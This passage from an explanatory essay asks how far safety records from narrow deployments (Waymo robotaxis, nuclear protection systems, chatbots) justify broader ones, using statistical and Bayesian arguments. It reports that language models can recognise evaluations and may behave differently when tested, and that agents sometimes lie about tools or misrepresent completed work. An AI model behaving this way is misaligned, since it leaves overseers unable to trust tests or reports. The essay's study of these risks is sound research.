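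The standard is similarly strict about statistical testing. For systems that rarely have to act, its assumptions, as listed by Bishop and Povyakalo, include more than 100 tests, no failures, and the same mix of cases in testing as in operation. The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000. If it handled all 5,000 without failure and they matched real emergencies, the confidence in that claim would be about 99.3%.

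A pressure sensor moved between two similar chemical plants could qualify as proven in use. A general-purpose chatbot would have trouble meeting any part of the proven-in-use rule, since its function is open-ended, its maker updates it often, and its users change. Waymo's driverless cars come closer to qualifying, but the company pools the miles driven by all its software versions, and a strict assessor would want evidence about the current version.

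The rule is conservative and can reject a safe product. It is useful because it requires engineers to write down the differences between the old use and the new one, which companies announcing an expansion seldom do.

### Evidence about the part nobody has observed

An analyst who knows what caused the incidents in a narrow deployment can sometimes tell which causes will also be present in a broader one. For example, Waymo publishes injury crashes on surface streets by type but says its freeway mileage is still too small to report. On surface streets, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Much of that reduction came from intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404, but freeways have no ordinary intersections and few pedestrians or cyclists. Rear-end, sideways, single-vehicle, secondary and motorcycle crashes also happen on freeways, and Waymo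 had 133 of these on surface streets against an expected 407. That 67% reduction is probably a better starting guess for freeways than 82%, but it is still only a guess, because these crashes happened at lower speeds and the method leaves out any cause of crashes that exists only on freeways.

Developers can use targeted tests to look for such causes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Tests like these let developers study rare and dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen on the road, but they cover only situations that somebody has thought to include.

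A chatbot may also recognise a test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues had a model judge whether conversations were tests, it identified 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations and wrongly flagged 5.4% of real ones. Replaying real conversations avoids most of this problem, but a new use has no real conversations to replay.

Expanding in stages produces the missing data directly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence*, formalise the common practice of starting small and using failure-free operation to justify each larger step. For the insurer's chatbot, the first step could be the 3,900 outside questions. If the outside rate were exactly 77 harmful answers per 100,000 questions, that step would produce about three, whereas a full launch would produce 77 for every 100,000 outside questions. But the early users have to resemble the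 later ones, so a trial with volunteers who enjoy new technology would leave much of the original doubt.

Conservative Bayesian methods combine evidence of these different kinds. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate before any data arrive. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a method that asks for much less, such as 90% confidence that the rate is at most some small value ε. It then assumes the most pessimistic prior that fits this belief. After n clean tasks, the confidence that the rate is no higher than a required limit b (larger than ε) is at least:

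θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose design reviews and targeted tests justify an initial confidence θ of 90% that the chatbot fails on at most 1 in 100,000 outside questions, and the maker needs a failure rate no higher than 1 in 10,000. If the chatbot then answers 30,000 outside questions without a failure, confidence that it meets the maker's limit rises to at least 99.3%. If it has answered no outside questions, that confidence stays at 90%, however many policyholders' questions it has answered without a failure.

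The weak point is the initial 90%, which has to be justified. A related technique uses one system's record to assess another. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* derives limits for a system B from failure-free operation of both A and B, given evidence that B is at least as reliable as A. The same approach can be applied to one product in two uses. If an assessor is 80% sure that the new use is no riskier than the old, even a perfect record in the old use can't guarantee more than 80% confidence about the new one. Any further confidence has to come from the product's record in the new use or from better reasons to think the two uses are alike.

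Imperfect records weaken these calculations further. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) gives separate results for assessors who know whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm and for those who don't.

### Waymo in new cities

Waymo's experience could be used to support treating a narrow deployment as evidence about a broader one. The company said in June that its safety performance "remained robust" while its operating environment changed substantially, with airport trips, a larger San Francisco Bay Area service and its first Atlanta results. However, Lin and colleagues argue that extending a conclusion beyond the operational design domain requires additional evidence.

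Waymo's published rates allow a test of the optimistic view. Suppose an analyst had only the records from Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, where Waymo has driven most, and wanted to predict its injury crashes in Austin and Atlanta. The analyst could assume the same crash rate as in those three cities (0.68 per million miles) or the same reduction compared with local human drivers (82%).

| Injury crashes through June 2026 | Predicted from the same rate per mile | Predicted from the same reduction | Observed |
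|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 6 | 10 | 7 |

Both predictions are compatible with what happened, given the small counts. This is impressive because the human benchmark in Atlanta is more than three times the one in Phoenix. Waymo's record in some cities was useful evidence about others. In July, the Carscoops headline *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggested the opposite, but the Austin figure in the IIHS study came from two crashes.

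It was also a fairly easy test. All five areas get little snow, the figures cover only surface streets, and Waymo chose when and where to expand. The calculation was made in retrospect, so nobody based a decision on it.

An overall rate can also hide a high crash rate in a new kind of driving. If 2% of Waymo's miles were in a new environment where its injury-crash rate was ten times higher than usual, its overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%. The June figures therefore can't show that airport trips are as safe as other trips.

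### Freeways and construction zones

In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the pause followed repeated incidents in construction zones, and California's regulators had called the cars an "imminent hazard" and taken them off the state's freeways.

The 271.3 million miles in Waymo's safety figures include no freeway driving. Human drivers have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on surface streets, so an analyst who used human road risks to extend Waymo's record would have predicted that freeways were easier, and could easily have missed the problem of a freeway lane closed for roadworks. More surface-street miles would have narrowed the interval around the surface-street rate without providing evidence about how the cars handle such a closure.

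Regulators acted on a pattern of hazardous behaviour, and Waymo has published no freeway crash rate to compare with the human one, so the episode doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. The overall rate may turn out to have been good, with poor performance in one situation. But a single situation that the narrow deployment hadn't covered was enough to stop the service. That is a reason to examine the uses outside the narrow deployment by kind of situation as well as by their average.

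It also weakens a more general argument for expansion. Waymo says that good results after release build confidence in its internal safety process, and so in future results in new areas. That is reasonable, and the results from Austin and Atlanta support it. But the company says its cars go through a formal safety review before deployment, so the freeway service presumably passed one. The process may therefore work less well for a new kind of road than for new cities.

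### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A chatbot can also fail for the first time in a use that hasn't changed, because the number of conversations has grown. A prompt that produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts will probably look safe in a test of 100 attempts. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures from small tests. They estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a bad answer, rather than only recording whether it did. They then measure how this probability rises among the riskiest prompts as the sample grows. They found that −ln(p), where p is the elicitation probability of those riskiest prompts, tends to fall by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number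 of prompts.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts each have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 each have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. If p is this minimum chance, −ln(p) falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, between the first group and the second, which is ten times rarer. If it falls by a third again with each of the next two tenfold steps, it reaches 4.1, so the riskiest 1 in 100,000 prompts should each have at least about a 1 in 60 chance. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably include none of them.

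Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without a forecast, an analyst who had seen no failures in 900 prompts would have only an upper bound on the failure rate.

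Other researchers use fewer samples to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes building a less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers often, and using its answers to estimate the original's rate. The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including any harmful answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites several more methods of this kind and notes that simulated deployments give less precise estimates when events are rare enough.

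This extends a safety record to a larger number of questions. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, so their method estimates rare failures only among the kinds of questions the record already covers. It gives no estimate for the 15% of questions that policyholders never ask.

A study by OpenAI researchers comes closer to testing a change of use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, then compared the failure rates with those in current ChatGPT use. The predictions were off by roughly a factor of three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. People's use of chatbots had changed over the intervening two or three years, so the result supports the optimistic view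 that failure rates in one kind of use can help predict those in another.

The predictions were much worse where the use had changed most. For six kinds of failure connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains mostly short conversations without tools, and about two thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages. This was still a mild test, because ordinary ChatGPT traffic includes far less agent work than Codex, OpenAI's coding product. A chat record seems to be decent evidence about later chat, but poor evidence about how agents will behave.

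Williams and colleagues' forecasts fit the same pattern. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each failure rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall as their simulation, which was closer in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, the simulation was closer in 8. An old record is therefore often a good forecast when little changes, but a company planning a large expansion has less reason to rely on one. The researchers warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do.

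### Open-ended tasks, attackers and new tools

The maker of a driving system can list road types, weather and speeds, and then estimate how much of the target use the system's record covers. Nobody can list everything that people will ask a chatbot, so its coverage is hard even to define. A statistical rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good partly addresses this problem. If 2,000 kinds of request have each appeared exactly once in 100,000 conversations, about 2% of future requests will be of kinds not yet seen. This holds only while the same people keep using the product in the same way, and the share could be much larger for a new audience.

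The way an analyst groups requests also affects how much a narrow deployment shows about a broad one. A narrow deployment's record may seem to cover "health questions" fully, even if it includes no uploaded scans. More specific groups would reveal the gap, but each would contain fewer incidents.

The mix of use may not be independent of the system's weaknesses when attackers choose what to send. In the simplified case, 100 tests on disputes without a failure were consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, which did little damage while disputes were 1% of the work. An attacker who discovers that disputes are the weak point can send only disputes. At a failure rate of 3%, 100 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Jones and colleagues state that their forecasts cover misuse by attackers who don't adapt, so real attackers could do better than the forecasts suggest.

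Giving an AI system new tools changes the system as well as its use. A chatbot that can only write text may give a wrong bank account number, but the user has a chance to notice. If the chatbot can also make payments, the same error could send money to the wrong account. The record from the text-only deployment may give a fair estimate of how often the model writes a wrong number. It can't be used to estimate how often that error leads to a wrong payment, or how much money is lost, because it includes no payments.

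Adding a tool to a model can create a new kind of failure. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast a form of browser misuse that first appeared with GPT-5.1 and can't happen in a model without a browser. They report that an automated review of simulated conversations would have found it before release, because those conversations already involved the browser. If an added ability creates a risk that old conversations don't bring out, even oversampling the dangerous ones won't reveal it.

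Simulating the tools may help. In tests on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the responses of real tools. At first, a second model picked the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had access to the original code, earlier tool responses and other aids, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. This is promising for testing new models on work that staff already do. For a new kind of work, the simulator would lack the old sessions that made it realistic.

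### From broad use to a narrow product

Inferring a narrow deployment's safety from a broad deployment's record seems more reliable than the reverse, because the broad record usually includes some of the narrow use. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has had 500 incidents in 5 million conversations, or 10 per 100,000. An accountancy firm wants to use the same model in a product that answers only tax questions, which make up 3% of those conversations.

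The firm can learn very little from the overall rate, because the rate for tax questions could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 500 incidents concerned tax, to 333 per 100,000, if all of them did (500 in 150,000 conversations). The firm needs the count for tax questions alone. With 15 incidents, for example, the rate would again be 10 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 16. That is much more informative than a small pilot, since even 2,000 conversations without an incident would be compatible with a rate of 150 per 100,000.

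Safety records from broad deployments have an advantage when their owners publish them by task, because they can contain more exposure to a narrow task than a specialised product would get in years. But the task has to be similar in both deployments. People who ask a general chatbot about tax may want to know a filing deadline, while a tax firm's clients bring complicated cases and may follow the answer without checking it. The comparison can be corrected for difficulty if someone grades the questions. The harm caused by unchecked answers will remain unmeasured unless the firm collects data on what clients do with them.

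A narrow product also changes the system more often than its maker may realise. The firm would add its own instructions and documents, which could reduce errors or introduce new ones. It could also lose protections that are part of the consumer product rather than the model, such as the separate system on Claude's website that shows crisis resources. Williams and colleagues' rates for ChatGPT exclude business accounts and traffic from products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so they don't directly describe a product like the firm's.

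The same problem arises in driving. Tesla's record for supervised FSD covers more than 8 billion miles, far more than its robotaxi service in Austin could drive in its first years. But the people supervising FSD prevented an unknown number of crashes, and the robotaxis have no driver to do so. Restricting the software to one city makes its task easier, while having no driver removes a safeguard, and the broad record can't show which effect is larger.

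A narrow scope does make it easier to collect new evidence. Bishop and colleagues contrast cars on public roads with vehicles that do limited, well-understood jobs in protected places, such as an autonomous crane in a factory or a heavy truck in an open-pit mine. The simpler environment makes these vehicles easier to develop and assess, even when the safety requirements are extreme. Similarly, the accountancy firm can list most of the tax questions its clients ask, test the finished product on them, and use the broad record mainly to decide which questions need the most tests.
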